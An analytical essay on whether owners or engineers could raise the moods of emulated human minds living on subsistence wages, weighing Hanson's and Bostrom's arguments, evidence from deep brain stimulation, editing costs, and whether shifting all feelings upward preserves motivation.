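# Could editing the moods of emulated minds make life at subsistence good?

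## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would copy a particular person's brain into software. The copy, called an emulation or "em", would think and act much as that person would, and whoever controlled it could run, pause, save and duplicate it. Since the 1990s a few economists and philosophers have asked how ems would live. Some expect competition among copies to push their pay down to roughly the cost of the hardware they run on. Some also expect that engineers could change an em's feelings directly, much as a drug changes a person's mood. If both predictions are right, there could be a huge population of workers who are very poor but feel very well. People disagree about whether that could happen and whether such lives would be good.

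### Emulations

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a program that merely wrote like a cheerful person would give little reason to think that anyone was cheerful, whereas an emulation would reproduce whatever in the brain makes the person cheerful. Whether the emulation would also be conscious is a separate question, but most writers on this topic assume that it would be.

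Nobody has emulated a human brain. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reported that researchers estimate it will take three to eight years to simulate the fruit fly brain, which has 140,000 neurons, and a few decades to simulate the human brain, which has 86 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues note that present models largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. Moods partly depend on neuromodulation, and a working emulation of a person would presumably have to include it.

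### How copying could lower wages

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, set out the wage argument in "If Uploads Come First", an essay in the magazine Extropy (1994). He imagines that someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulation who practises contract law. She asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living, and she agrees if its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. She may agree even if the copy starts out in debt for its hardware, as long as its wages also cover the repayments. An emulation who reasons like this will keep accepting copies until wages fall to her minimum. Human parents cannot respond to high legal fees nearly as quickly, because a child needs decades before it can practise law, while a copy can start the same day.

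To take invented figures, suppose that clients spend 1,000 a day on contract lawyers however many there are, so N equally good lawyers earn 1,000/N each. Running one emulation costs 10 a day, including loan repayments. With ten lawyers at work, each earns 100, and an eleventh would still earn about 81 a day after costs, so more copies enter the market. Hanson's lawyer wants 2 a day beyond her running costs to consider a life worth having, so she stops copying herself when there are 83 lawyers, because an 84th would pull the wage below 12. A rival who wants only 0.5 a day beyond running costs continues until there are 95.

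| Lawyers at work | Daily wage | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.00 | 90.00 |
| 50 | 20.00 | 10.00 |
| 83 | 12.05 | 2.05 |
| 95 | 10.53 | 0.53 |

The last column shows the worker's slack, which is what it produces minus what it costs to run. Clients spend the same amount as before and more than nine times as many lawyers are working, but slack per lawyer has nearly disappeared. The first lawyer would no longer agree to be copied, and a biological lawyer, who has to buy food, left the trade long before. The wage falls to the lowest amount that a capable worker will accept. Hanson concludes that even a few emulations with low enough minimums would be enough to bring it down.

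The argument depends mainly on two assumptions, which Hanson states in a passage from his later book that the economist Bryan Caplan reproduces at Econlib. The first is that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves into new jobs, and the second is that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. Under those conditions, talent also stops earning higher pay, because copies of the best lawyer can be as plentiful as copies of any other.

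Hanson's 1994 essay describes two limits on how far wages might fall. One is a limit of values, reached when no capable emulation thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. The other is a limit of subsistence, reached when workers paid any less would work so badly that they could not cover even their reduced costs. He expects wages to fall past the first limit, because each round of copying favours people who "value life even when life is hard". He expects emulations to lose the frills but not to become as poor as possible, because spending that makes a worker more productive in the long run would survive. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2020) likewise argues that if production of digital minds continues until wages equal the cost of one more mind, wages could sink towards "machine subsistence levels".

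It is less clear how close to subsistence wages would settle. In *The Age of Em*, the book-length version of the scenario, Hanson (2016) puts almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, he said that wages would "barely cover the cost for an em to exist". In *Book review* (2016), Bayesian Investor asks whether this means 50% above subsistence or 1%. An unsigned reply under the review, apparently Hanson's, gives 10% as a guess at the typical figure. These statements are hard to reconcile. An emulation earning four times its running costs could buy a good deal of leisure, while one earning 10% above them could buy very little.

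The scenario is also improbable. Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes Hanson as giving his exact version odds of much less than one in a thousand, though Hanson expects at least 10% of possible futures to resemble it closely enough for his analysis to help. Hanson also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, which now looks unlikely because human emulation is still decades away. Sandberg, a researcher who has worked on emulation, nonetheless thinks the economics of copyable minds is fairly robust whatever the sociological details. The argument about wages and moods concerns what would follow if the scenario came about, so readers can follow it without believing that it will.

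A subsistence wage, then, is a fact about income, and it leaves open how well or badly the life it pays for goes.

### Life on that wage

Hanson thinks life at subsistence would go rather well for emulations. They mostly work in virtual offices, for perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. A typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so its day passes in under a minute and a half. In the opening chapters of *The Age of Em*, he describes spectacular virtual surroundings without intense hunger, cold, grime, illness or pain. Emulations don't need to eat, clean or take medicine, though they can if they like. Most of their jobs are at least modestly challenging, and poverty carries little shame because nearly everyone is poor. A worker who falls behind younger rivals can retire to a much slower speed, which is cheap because the cost of running a mind is roughly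 proportional to its speed.

Many of these lives are short. A "spur" is a copy that splits off at the start of a workday, does one task, often for about a subjective hour, and then ends or retires. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three but loses whatever the copy might have learned. Hanson thinks emulations would see the end of a spur as a choice about what to remember, and hardly as a death. He also expects most emulations at any given moment to be spurs. If so, most experience in this world would be of work, and its average quality would depend heavily on how work feels.

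Hanson expects most emulated minds, or "ems", to be glad of their lives: "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." Besides comfort, good feeling in his scenario has two main sources. The first is selection, since nearly all ems descend from the thousand or so humans who suit the jobs best, and Hanson expects these to be workaholics who love what they do. The second is the snapshot, a saved state of an em from which new copies can start. Nobody would bother to treat a depressed or lovesick worker if they could go back to a version saved before the trouble began.

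Caplan, in a second piece at Econlib (2016), thinks this much too optimistic. If the people who create emulations can spare them hunger and pain, they can also threaten them with both, and he sees no reason why they wouldn't. Hanson answers that employers in advanced economies almost never use pain, which suggests that it motivates skilled workers poorly. Caplan replies that free workers would quit, and that regimes which held slaves used pain readily. Neither argument settles the matter, but Caplan's does show that Hanson needs a further argument to establish that owners would provide the comforts on his list, and not just that they could.

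In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion of a book by Bostrom, one commenter points out that escaping cold and hunger brings a limited benefit, and that luxurious surroundings can give only so much pleasure.

### What there is to edit

Psychologists use the word affect for how good or bad a mind feels. It covers passing feelings, like a flash of irritation, as well as moods, which can last for hours or weeks and need not be about anything in particular. Hedonic zero is the point at which experience is neither good nor bad. People seem to live above it on average. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), cites surveys in which average affect was about 0.52 on a scale from -1 to 1. But respondents reported how often they had recently had various good and bad feelings, so a score of zero means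 an even balance between the two, which a person could reach by swinging between joy and misery without ever feeling neutral.

After a promotion or a bereavement, a person's mood tends to drift back towards its usual level, called the hedonic set point. Shulman and Bostrom describe some of the mechanisms: boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure we take in anything repeated or constant, and hunger and libido limit other pleasures. They attribute this to evolution, which shaped pleasure and pain to motivate behaviour that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they enjoyed life. This would also explain why someone living in a virtual palace might stop enjoying it after a month.

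Motivation is what a mind is driven to do, which can differ from what makes it feel good. Hanson, whom Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *The Opposite of What Robin Says*, notes that people choose money over sleep and a useful internship over an interesting one, even when they expect the choice to make them less happy. Caplan finds the underlying research fascinating but rejects the conclusions Hanson draws from it.

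"Making an emulation happier" could mean several things. Suppose an emulated auditor has spent nine hours on a dull set of accounts. An engineer could raise her mood, as a stimulant or a glass of wine might. She would feel better that afternoon but, if nothing else changed, would probably return to her usual mood by the next day. The engineer could instead raise her set point, so that she still has better and worse days but her mood returns to a higher level after each. Or the engineer could alter her drives, so that she wants to finish the accounts and no longer wants to go home.

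This last edit need not make her feel any better. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, quoted by Hanson in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, expects employers to make it right away. He predicts that they would greatly reduce sexual desire "about ten minutes after the advent of the Age of Em" and add stimulants until workers never wanted to think about anything except the task. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an extreme case, a digital mind whose preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. Such a mind gets what it wants without anyone having to do anything. On theories that equate well-being with satisfied preferences, it may be doing very well, but we can't infer from this how it feels.

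### The proposal

Bostrom argues that emulations' hedonic tone, his term for how pleasant or unpleasant experience is, would be easy to adjust through the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery, making it "a matter of choice". It would therefore be a mistake to judge how emulations feel by imagining ourselves in their circumstances. For this reason, he considers both Hanson's list of comforts and the opposite worry about long hours largely irrelevant.

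The hopeful proposal is that someone should set the moods of emulated workers high enough that their lives are good even if competition drives wages down to subsistence. The philosopher David Pearce had already suggested something similar for biological minds, which he thought could run on "gradients of bliss" instead of the full range from pain to pleasure.

Editing moods is appealing because extra income mostly turns into extra workers unless somebody restricts copying. Suppose a charity gives each of the 95 lawyers in the example 5 a day. Copying becomes attractive again, and new lawyers enter until there are 181 of them, each with 0.52 left over, almost exactly as before. A better mood is not lost this way. It is part of the mind, so every copy has it from the start, and if it costs next to nothing to maintain, even a worker with almost nothing left over can keep it.

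Editing moods could, however, make the poverty deeper. Hanson's lawyer turned down copies at wages below 12 a day because she did not think their lives would be worth living. With her mood lifted, she might accept 10.10, and the wage would fall too. Someone who cares only about how lives feel may not mind this. But pay and mood could not be set independently, and workers with raised moods would have less to fall back on if the editing failed or stopped.

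Bostrom does not present adjustable moods as a solution, because he asks who would choose them. In the laissez-faire economy he is considering, with many competing powers and little regulation, the owners of capital would choose, and they want the highest return on their investment in workers. How happy emulations would be then depends on which states of mind are most productive in their jobs, and Bostrom thinks nobody yet knows whether those states are pleasant.

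The proposal therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether the editing can work. Hanson assumes that scientists will understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of tweaks, while Bostrom expects mood to be easy to adjust. Both could be right if mood is one of the things a crude tweak can change. But a worker who felt wonderful and no longer cared about her work would soon fail to earn enough to pay for the hardware she runs on. The second question is whether the editing would be done for the worker's benefit or for that of the owner who controls it.

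## How could an emulation's mood be changed, and what would it cost?

The ways of changing an emulation's mood differ mainly in how much an engineer would have to know about brains. Copying an emulation when it is in a good mood takes almost no knowledge, while making its temperament permanently more cheerful might take a lot. There is some evidence from humans about the methods in between, because doctors already alter mood with drugs and electrodes, and psychologists have measured how far a person's usual mood can move.

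### Copying a good moment

Hanson thinks an emulation could afford to save an archive copy of itself at least every five subjective minutes. A year of these copies would give an owner about 100,000 moments to choose from. The owner could pick a moment when the emulation was rested, cheerful and keen to start work, and begin every new copy there. This doesn't change how the brain works, and the owner only needs to know that the emulation felt good, which the emulation can report.

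How much this achieves depends on how long the copy runs. To use invented figures, suppose that at the chosen moment her mood is 2 points above her usual level on a ten-point scale, and that this lift halves each day. Over a life of T days, the average lift is 2 × (1 − 2^(−T)) / (T × ln 2). A spur, the short-lived copy that Hanson expects to do most of the work, might last an hour and would average a lift of 1.97 points. A copy that runs for a month would average only 0.10. If most workers are spurs, an owner could therefore raise the mood of most of the workforce without any brain science.

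A snapshot can't supply a mood the person has never had. Good moods also tend to have causes, so a copy of a woman made on the afternoon she got engaged may want to call her fiancé instead of doing the accounts. An owner who returns to a happier version also loses whatever the worker has learned since, and Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour frequently replacing old minds with the newest versions.

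An owner could avoid some of this by selecting among trainees. Hanson expects employers to train one emulation and then copy it many times, and to want a lot of variation among the trainees so that they can keep the best. They could keep one who was both capable and cheerful. This would select for lasting temperament as well as passing mood, but only within the range found among the trainees.

### Simulated drugs

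Many drugs change mood by acting on receptors, the proteins through which neurons respond to chemical signals. If an emulation included those receptors, an engineer could reproduce a drug's effect by simulating its action on them. She would need to know what the drug does to the receptors, but not why this makes people feel better. The effect would last as long as the simulated dose, which she could hold constant because no liver would break the drug down. She could also confine the dose to one region of the brain, which a pill can't do.

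Pain relief might be simpler still. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes treating virtual animals by analogy with real ones, so an experimenter who must spare a rat pain should also spare an emulated rat. In an interview about the paper for Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he suggested virtual painkillers "way better than real painkillers", because the programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports his more drastic option of omitting the pain systems from the simulation.

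People born with little sense of pain lack its warning of injury, but an office worker in a virtual body has less need of that warning. She also has less to gain from the painkiller, because her suffering is more likely to be boredom, dread and disappointment, which are harder to find in the brain and delete. Ars Technica makes a similar point about animals, arguing that the remedy would be enough only if pain were their only source of suffering.

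A faithful emulation would also reproduce the drawbacks of real drugs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo written in 2026, notes that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories. A trainee kept calm with them might therefore remember little of her training. Brains also adjust to many drugs, so the same dose comes to have less effect. Freezing the slow changes in an emulation's synapses might prevent this, but a brain needs those changes to learn. According to the memo, a frozen emulation would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most.

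Copying is a better remedy for tolerance, because every worker can start from a snapshot saved before the first dose, before she has adapted. Again, this helps short-lived copies most. A worker who keeps her job for years would still adapt, unless someone worked out which slow changes produce tolerance and which store her skills.

### Simulated electrodes

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver electrical pulses to a small region of the brain. An emulation would need no surgery, since an engineer could add the current directly to its simulated neurons. The engineer would need to know which region to stimulate and how strongly, and treatment of human patients gives some idea of both.

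The science writer Lone Frank describes one such patient in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

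| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, at which he felt roughly normal on both measures. The next day he asked to go home a "little happier". Synofzik refused, saying that a person should leave room for natural swings of mood. The patient gave in, and soon stopped coming to his check-ups. Synofzik and two colleagues discussed the case in a 2012 paper, "How Happy Is Too Happy?". They did not think raising happiness this way was necessarily unethical, but they saw no evidence yet that it would benefit the person enough to justify the cost.

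These ratings come from one man in one session, so we don't know how a month at 4 volts would have felt or whether he could have held down a job. But his mood ratings rose from near the bottom of the scale to the top while everything else in his life stayed the same. More current is not always better, because his anxiety came back at 5 volts.

The effect seems to depend on keeping the current on. *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment* describes a patient who switched off his stimulator to save the battery, relapsed completely within 24 hours and recovered when he switched it on again. In *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, doctors switched on one more electrode contact in a man's brain, and his score on a scale of bad mood fell at once from 43 to −4. He felt ecstatic, paced the room and grabbed an examiner by the leg. Once he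 was back on his usual settings, he scored 46 and was fairly calm.

Some of the elation may wear off even if the settings stay the same. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* draws on interviews with 18 patients. Seven had spells of overexcitement after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. The spells lasted about two days, and most of the seven wished they had lasted longer. Nine of the 18 patients reported memory problems and six had trouble finding words, both of which would matter to an employer.

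Doctors disagree about which brain circuit to target. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who helped pioneer the treatment for severe depression, told Frank that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" by quietening a region that is overactive in depressed people. She does not think this would help someone whose life merely isn't good enough. She also expects people with electrodes in the reward system to demand more and more current, and Frank found a published case of a woman who stimulated herself compulsively. Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist who treats depression through the reward system, replied that he had never seen his patients become overexcited. For an emulated worker who is not depressed, only targeting the reward system offers much hope, and it carries the risk Mayberg describes, that the worker will demand more and more stimulation.

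### Turning a dial, and moving the set point

Simulated drugs and electrodes imitate things that doctors can already do. An emulation's program would also contain numbers that no doctor can set directly, such as how much serotonin a type of neuron releases, or how strongly dopamine changes the activity of its target cells. An engineer could multiply one of these by 1.05 throughout the brain and see how the worker felt. She could work by slow trial and error, without a theory of happiness. The setting would stay until somebody changed it, though the rest of the brain might adjust to compensate.

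Brains use the same chemicals for several purposes. Dopamine, for example, is involved in movement and learning as well as reward, so the engineer is unlikely to find a number that controls only mood. According to the 2026 memo, changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. It expects that an emulation whose rules for changing its synapses were slightly wrong would remain coherent but differ a little from the original person in learning, emotional regulation and personality, much as someone might after years on a drug. The memo treats this as an accident that might spoil an emulation. Someone tuning mood would be making the same kind of change on purpose, and would have to show that only mood had changed.

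A more ambitious edit would raise the hedonic set point itself. Twin studies give some idea of how much set points depend on a person's biology. Researchers compare identical twins with fraternal twins to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. Bartels (2015), in *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, found 30 twin-family studies of well-being and related measures, with estimates ranging from 0 to 64%. *Genetics, personality and wellbeing* reports averages that are closer together, 36% from Bartels's own pooled analysis and 40% from another, which covered more than 30,000 twins. It also reports that genes account for most of the stability in people's well-being over time.

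A heritability of 40% means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in mood among people as they live now. It doesn't mean that 40% of any one person's mood is fixed, and it doesn't limit how far an engineer could change an emulation's mood by editing its simulated synapses. It does suggest that some people's brains are built in a way that keeps them happier than average, so one cheap way to give an emulation a high set point would be to scan a person who already has one.

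Set points also change during life. The psychologists Lykken and Tellegen concluded that people adapt quickly and completely to whatever happens to them. Later studies by Lucas, Diener and others, summarised in *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, found that happiness is fairly stable but can change a lot and stay changed. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* reports findings by Diener's group that people adapted completely to marriage but did not fully adapt to unemployment or severe disability even after many years. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, however, lists marriage among the events with lasting effects.

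So the set point can change, but the clearest lasting shifts in this research are downward. There is less evidence that anyone can raise it deliberately. In *Stability and Change in Genetic and Environmental Influences on Well-Being*, Haworth, Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave 750 adolescent twins ten weeks of online exercises, including acts of kindness and expressions of gratitude, and their well-being improved. That is encouraging, but an improvement over ten weeks may not mean that their set point changed.

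Shulman and Bostrom think designers could weaken boredom and tolerance in digital minds, so that intense pleasure could last. They think the same change would be harder and riskier in biological humans, because brain surgery and elaborate drug treatment may be impractical or expensive, and a radical change might destroy the person's identity or other things we value about being human. They are comparing humans with digital minds built from scratch, and an emulation falls somewhere between the two. It wouldn't need surgery, but it is a copy of a person, and a large enough edit could mean it no longer counts as a copy of that person. Large edits also carry a commercial risk for its owner, since the more a worker differs from the snapshot she was copied from, the less the snapshot's good record predicts how she will perform.

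### What present models contain

Every method here except selecting snapshots and scanning cheerful people depends on neuromodulation, which present brain models mostly leave out. Much of the data needed to model it is also missing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can record activity across nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, and from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but can track neuromodulators only sparsely. Researchers have mapped every connection in several adult fruit fly brains, but most such maps contain little information about the molecules at each connection. An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but can't distinguish one receptor protein from another, according to the 2026 memo. A newer technique, which swells brain tissue in a gel so that ordinary microscopes can resolve synapses, can label four to six molecular targets at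 a time.

The memo names BAAIWorm, a model of the roundworm *C. elegans*, as the most advanced simulation of a whole animal in 2026. It reproduces basic movement, but it can't learn because its synapses never change, and it isn't a copy of any individual worm. Max Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, has guessed that a first human brain emulation might arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. The memo quotes his caveat that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. According to the memo, he probably has in mind a generic brain with fixed synapses, which could not learn a job or settle into a new mood over several weeks.

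Respondents to the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) likewise did not expect emulations soon. One pointed to Europe's Human Brain Project, parts of which fell well short of their goals after ten years. They thought emulations, if they come at all, will probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence, though AI could make them arrive sooner.

### Could engineers learn by trial and error?

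Hanson expects engineers to manage only limited tweaks, a view that goes back to his essay in Extropy. There he compared uploading a mind to moving a program to a different computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she knows its language. He doubted that anyone could then rearrange the mind's contents much. Evolution itself mostly left old brain systems alone and wrapped new ones around them. He also thought that brain models that got details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. In his later book, he thinks emulations are more likely to have weaker inclinations, such as for art, sex or parenting, and unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely.

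The opposing view is that copying would make ignorance much less of an obstacle. A psychiatrist today can't restore a patient's brain to its state before the prescription, or compare the patient with an identical person who never took the drug. An engineer working with emulations could do both. She could start a thousand copies from one snapshot, give each a different setting except for one unchanged control, and discard every edit that failed. Within weeks she might have a worker who loved the job, even if she never learned why the edit worked. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* makes a related case for emulation as a research tool, because it would combine the biological realism of a brain with the ease of altering a computer model.

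This argument seems persuasive for edits that act quickly. Synofzik found his patient's best range in one session because the man could say at once how he felt. A new set point takes much longer to test, since the engineer has to wait for setbacks and see where the worker's mood settles afterwards. At Hanson's typical speed of a thousand times human, a subjective year would take less than nine hours. But the memo estimates that early emulations could run at no more than about five times human speed, so a subjective year would take at least about 73 days. Its central estimate is that each emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost around $40,000 an hour. Testing a single copy for a subjective year would therefore cost about $70 million, and the control would cost the same.

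At those prices, hardly anyone would employ an emulation for ordinary work anyway. Once hardware is cheap enough for Hanson's economy to exist, fast tuning becomes much more plausible, and engineers could probably achieve much more by trial and error than their understanding of the brain would suggest. The copies used in the trials would have to live through the settings that failed.

### Paid once, or paid by every copy

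Each human patient has to pay for their own mood control. Frank puts the stimulator at $20,000 and the operation and hospital care at another $50,000 to $100,000, with a new battery every three to five years. For emulations, nearly all of the expense would be in finding an edit that works, because applying it to another copy of the same person would cost almost nothing. Some of the research might also apply to other people, since according to the memo, most individual differences are probably in the brain's wiring, and the rules by which synapses change are largely shared.

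The cost of an edit per worker per day is then roughly

R / (N × T) + L × W + C

where R is the cost of the research, N the number of copies that use the edit, T the number of days each copy works, L the share of output that the edit costs, W the value of a day's output, and C any extra running cost. C is probably close to zero. The memo finds that the size of the hardware bill depends mainly on the memory needed to store the synapses, and a cheerful brain does not obviously need more of them than a gloomy one.

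Suppose the research costs 100 million and each copy works for 1,000 days. Suppose also that each copy produces 10.53 a day and costs 10 to run, like Hanson's contract lawyers when 95 of them were competing, and that the edit makes it 1% less productive.

| Copies using the edit | Research, per copy per day | Lost output, per copy per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.00 | 0.11 | 100.11 |
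| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The research is ruinously expensive if only a thousand copies share the edit, but with ten million copies, nearly all of the cost is lost output, which stays the same per copy however many share the edit. Ten million workers lose about 1.05 million a day, so in 95 days they lose more than the whole research budget. If the edit reduced output by 5% instead, it would use up the entire 0.53 that each worker has left after running costs. An owner could therefore justify a very expensive search for an edit that doesn't reduce output, but could not afford to use one that reduced it by more than 5%, even if the edit itself were free.

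The same calculation applies to the simpler methods. Restoring a worker from a happier snapshot needs almost no research, but if the snapshot predates a month of training, every copy will work less well without that training. A simulated sedative that blurs memory has the same drawback.

A low cost also doesn't guarantee a low price. Hanson expected trained emulations to sell, like software, for well above the cost of making another copy, so that whoever paid for the training could recover the money. A company that had spent 100 million on a better mood would want to recover its money too. Unless a rival offered something as good, the company could charge each of these workers almost everything she had left.

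## Can all feeling be shifted upward without losing motivation?

A contract lawyer who earns 10.53 a day and costs 10 to run can give up only about 5% of her output for a better mood. David Pearce's proposal, gradients of bliss, would not reduce her output if it worked as he hopes. It assumes that the differences between feelings guide our choices. If finishing a contract feels better than leaving it half done, the lawyer will finish it, whether the two options feel like 2 and −3 or like 12 and 7. An engineer could then raise all her feelings by 10, and she would work just as before.

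### Choosing by differences

David Hume suggested something close to this in 1779. BLTC's *Life in the Far North*, an essay setting out Pearce's argument, quotes the passage. Hume thought animals might enjoy themselves all the time and feel "a diminution of pleasure" instead of pain when they were thirsty or tired. They would still look for water. Pearce restates this in terms of information. He argues that feelings guide behaviour according to how well they distinguish one situation from another, and that their absolute position between agony and bliss doesn't matter.

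The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has objected that emotion is a compass, and that a compass stuck on north is worthless. Pearce replies with the example of hyperthymic people, whose usual mood is far above average. They still have some days that are better than others and enjoy some activities more than others, so their feelings can still guide them. The same is true of people with chronic depression, who find some days less terrible than others. Gilbert's objection does hold against a cruder edit that makes everything feel equally wonderful. Pearce compares this to a pill that makes people laugh as hard at a terrible pun as at real wit. A better pill would make every joke funnier but leave good jokes funnier than bad ones.

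### The effect of adding a constant

There is an exact version of this argument for reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most of a number called the reward. Suppose the agent acts for T steps, and chooses its actions to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(T−1) r_(T−1)

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they come. If a programmer adds a constant c to every reward, the total rises by

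c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

or simply by Tc if there is no discounting. The agent's actions don't appear in this expression. If T is fixed, every plan gains the same amount, and whichever plan was best before is still best. Brian Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, works through the undiscounted case and notes that discounting makes no difference.

The result no longer holds if the agent can affect how long it lives. With c = 5 and γ = 0.9, the shift adds 32.6 to the total discounted reward of a ten-step life but only 9.5 to that of a two-step life, so it favours plans that lead to longer lives. Tomasik points out that an agent with only negative rewards would try to end its life as soon as possible, while one with only positive rewards would try to prolong it.

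Suppose an hour of filing feels like −1 to an emulation and an hour of answering complaints feels like −3. She can also quit, but then her owner switches her off and she feels nothing, which counts as 0.

| Option | Original feelings | Work raised by 5 | Everything raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Complaints | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Quitting | 0 | 0 | 5 |

She prefers filing to complaints by the same margin in every column. At first she would rather quit than do either, but once the engineer has raised her feelings about work, she would rather do either than quit. The last column can't apply if quitting means being switched off, because nobody would be there to feel better about it. It could apply if quitting meant going home to do something else, and then she would quit, as she would have originally. So a shift can change her choice between experience and nothing without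 changing her choices among experiences. Anyone who hopes to make her life worth living should welcome that change.

The shift has a less welcome effect on emulations that end when their task is finished. Suppose a spur's only job is an audit. Each hour of it feels like −1, finishing gives her a burst of satisfaction worth 10, and then she ends. She could do the audit in three hours or spread it over six.

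| | Done in three hours | Spread over six |
|---|---|---|
| Original feelings | 7 | 4 |
| Every hour raised by 5 | 22 | 34 |
| Every hour raised by 5, and she runs for six hours either way | 37 | 34 |

Before the edit, she works fast to get the tedium over with. Afterwards, each hour at her desk scores 4 for how it feels, so she does better by dawdling. In the last row, her owner lets her spend whatever is left of the six hours on leisure, which scores 5 an hour, and working fast again beats dawdling by 3, as it did before the edit. But three hours of leisure after three hours of work doubles the hardware bill, which a worker with 5% to spare can't cover. The owner could instead make her satisfaction at finishing shrink by 5 for every hour she delays, but that takes a much more precise edit than a general lift in mood.

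Real people don't simply add up their feelings. An auditor might finish promptly because a client is waiting or someone is checking on her. Still, the problem is worst for spurs, because they benefit most from starting in a good mood and exist only until they finish their work.

### If behaviour stays the same, has the pain gone?

The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert raised a deeper difficulty in lecture notes titled *Marvin Minsky, The Emotion Machine, chapter 3*. He tried to imagine a robot that learns only through pleasure. If it got pleasure from looking after an injured leg, it would probably injure itself to enjoy the recovery. If it got pleasure from narrowly avoiding injury, it would go looking for danger. If it felt happier the safer it was, Schubert wondered what would stop it from neglecting an accidental injury.

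Schubert then considered raising the whole scale, so that an injured robot feels fairly good and an uninjured one feels better. If this doesn't change behaviour, the injured robot will still yell for help, struggle to get its leg repaired, and do everything else that a suffering robot does. Schubert concluded that the pain would apparently still be there.

Tomasik makes the same objection more generally in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He is a functionalist about feelings, which means he thinks that what a feeling is depends on what sets it off and what it leads the person to think, say and do. If so, two minds that work exactly alike must feel the same. Changing −3 to 2 in a program that otherwise runs as before changes only how the programmer has written the numbers. A computer stores negative numbers as strings of ones and zeros, as it does positive ones.

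Minsky's account of suffering in *From Pain to Suffering* (2005), a draft of the chapter that Schubert was discussing, makes this objection more concrete. In this account, pain pushes other goals aside and makes it hard to think about anything else. If it lasts, more and more of the mind gets caught up in trying to stop it. Minsky thinks much of the misery of suffering is the frustration of losing the freedom to choose what to think about. If he is right, an engineer who left the disruption in place would also leave much of the suffering. Removing the disruption would change the worker's behavior, probably by letting the worker get more done.

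The objection is convincing against a shift that only relabels numbers and changes nothing else, but the proposed methods, such as a simulated drug or electrode, would change how an emulation's neurons fire. Afterwards she would describe her day differently, and she might laugh more and sleep better. The man in Tübingen stopped behaving as if he were miserable once his doctor turned up the voltage. The proposal needs only her work, not everything about her, to stay about the same.

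Tomasik accepts that this weaker version is possible. People with very different hedonic set points hold jobs and take part in society, and their abilities are similar even though their brains must work somewhat differently. He also gives the example of a mathematics teacher, who may get much the same results by making lessons fun as by threatening to fail students who don't study. But he doubts that a functioning civilisation could eliminate pain, because he expects that some systems will always need to respond to bad news much as an animal in pain does.

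I find the comparison between cheerful and gloomy people

 persuasive for modest shifts. It says little about large ones, because even very cheerful people feel grief, fear and toothache. They may depend on those feelings more than their usual good mood suggests.

### Where is zero?

Pearce wants all feelings to stay above hedonic zero, so it matters where zero is. Tomasik uses headaches and music to illustrate the difficulty of locating it. Here are three ways of scoring the same four experiences.

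| Experience | Scoring A | Scoring B | Scoring C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad headache | −5 | −6 | 1,042 |
| Mild headache | −1 | −2 | 1,046 |
| No headache | 0 | −1 | 1,047 |
| Pleasant music | 1 | 0 | 1,048 |

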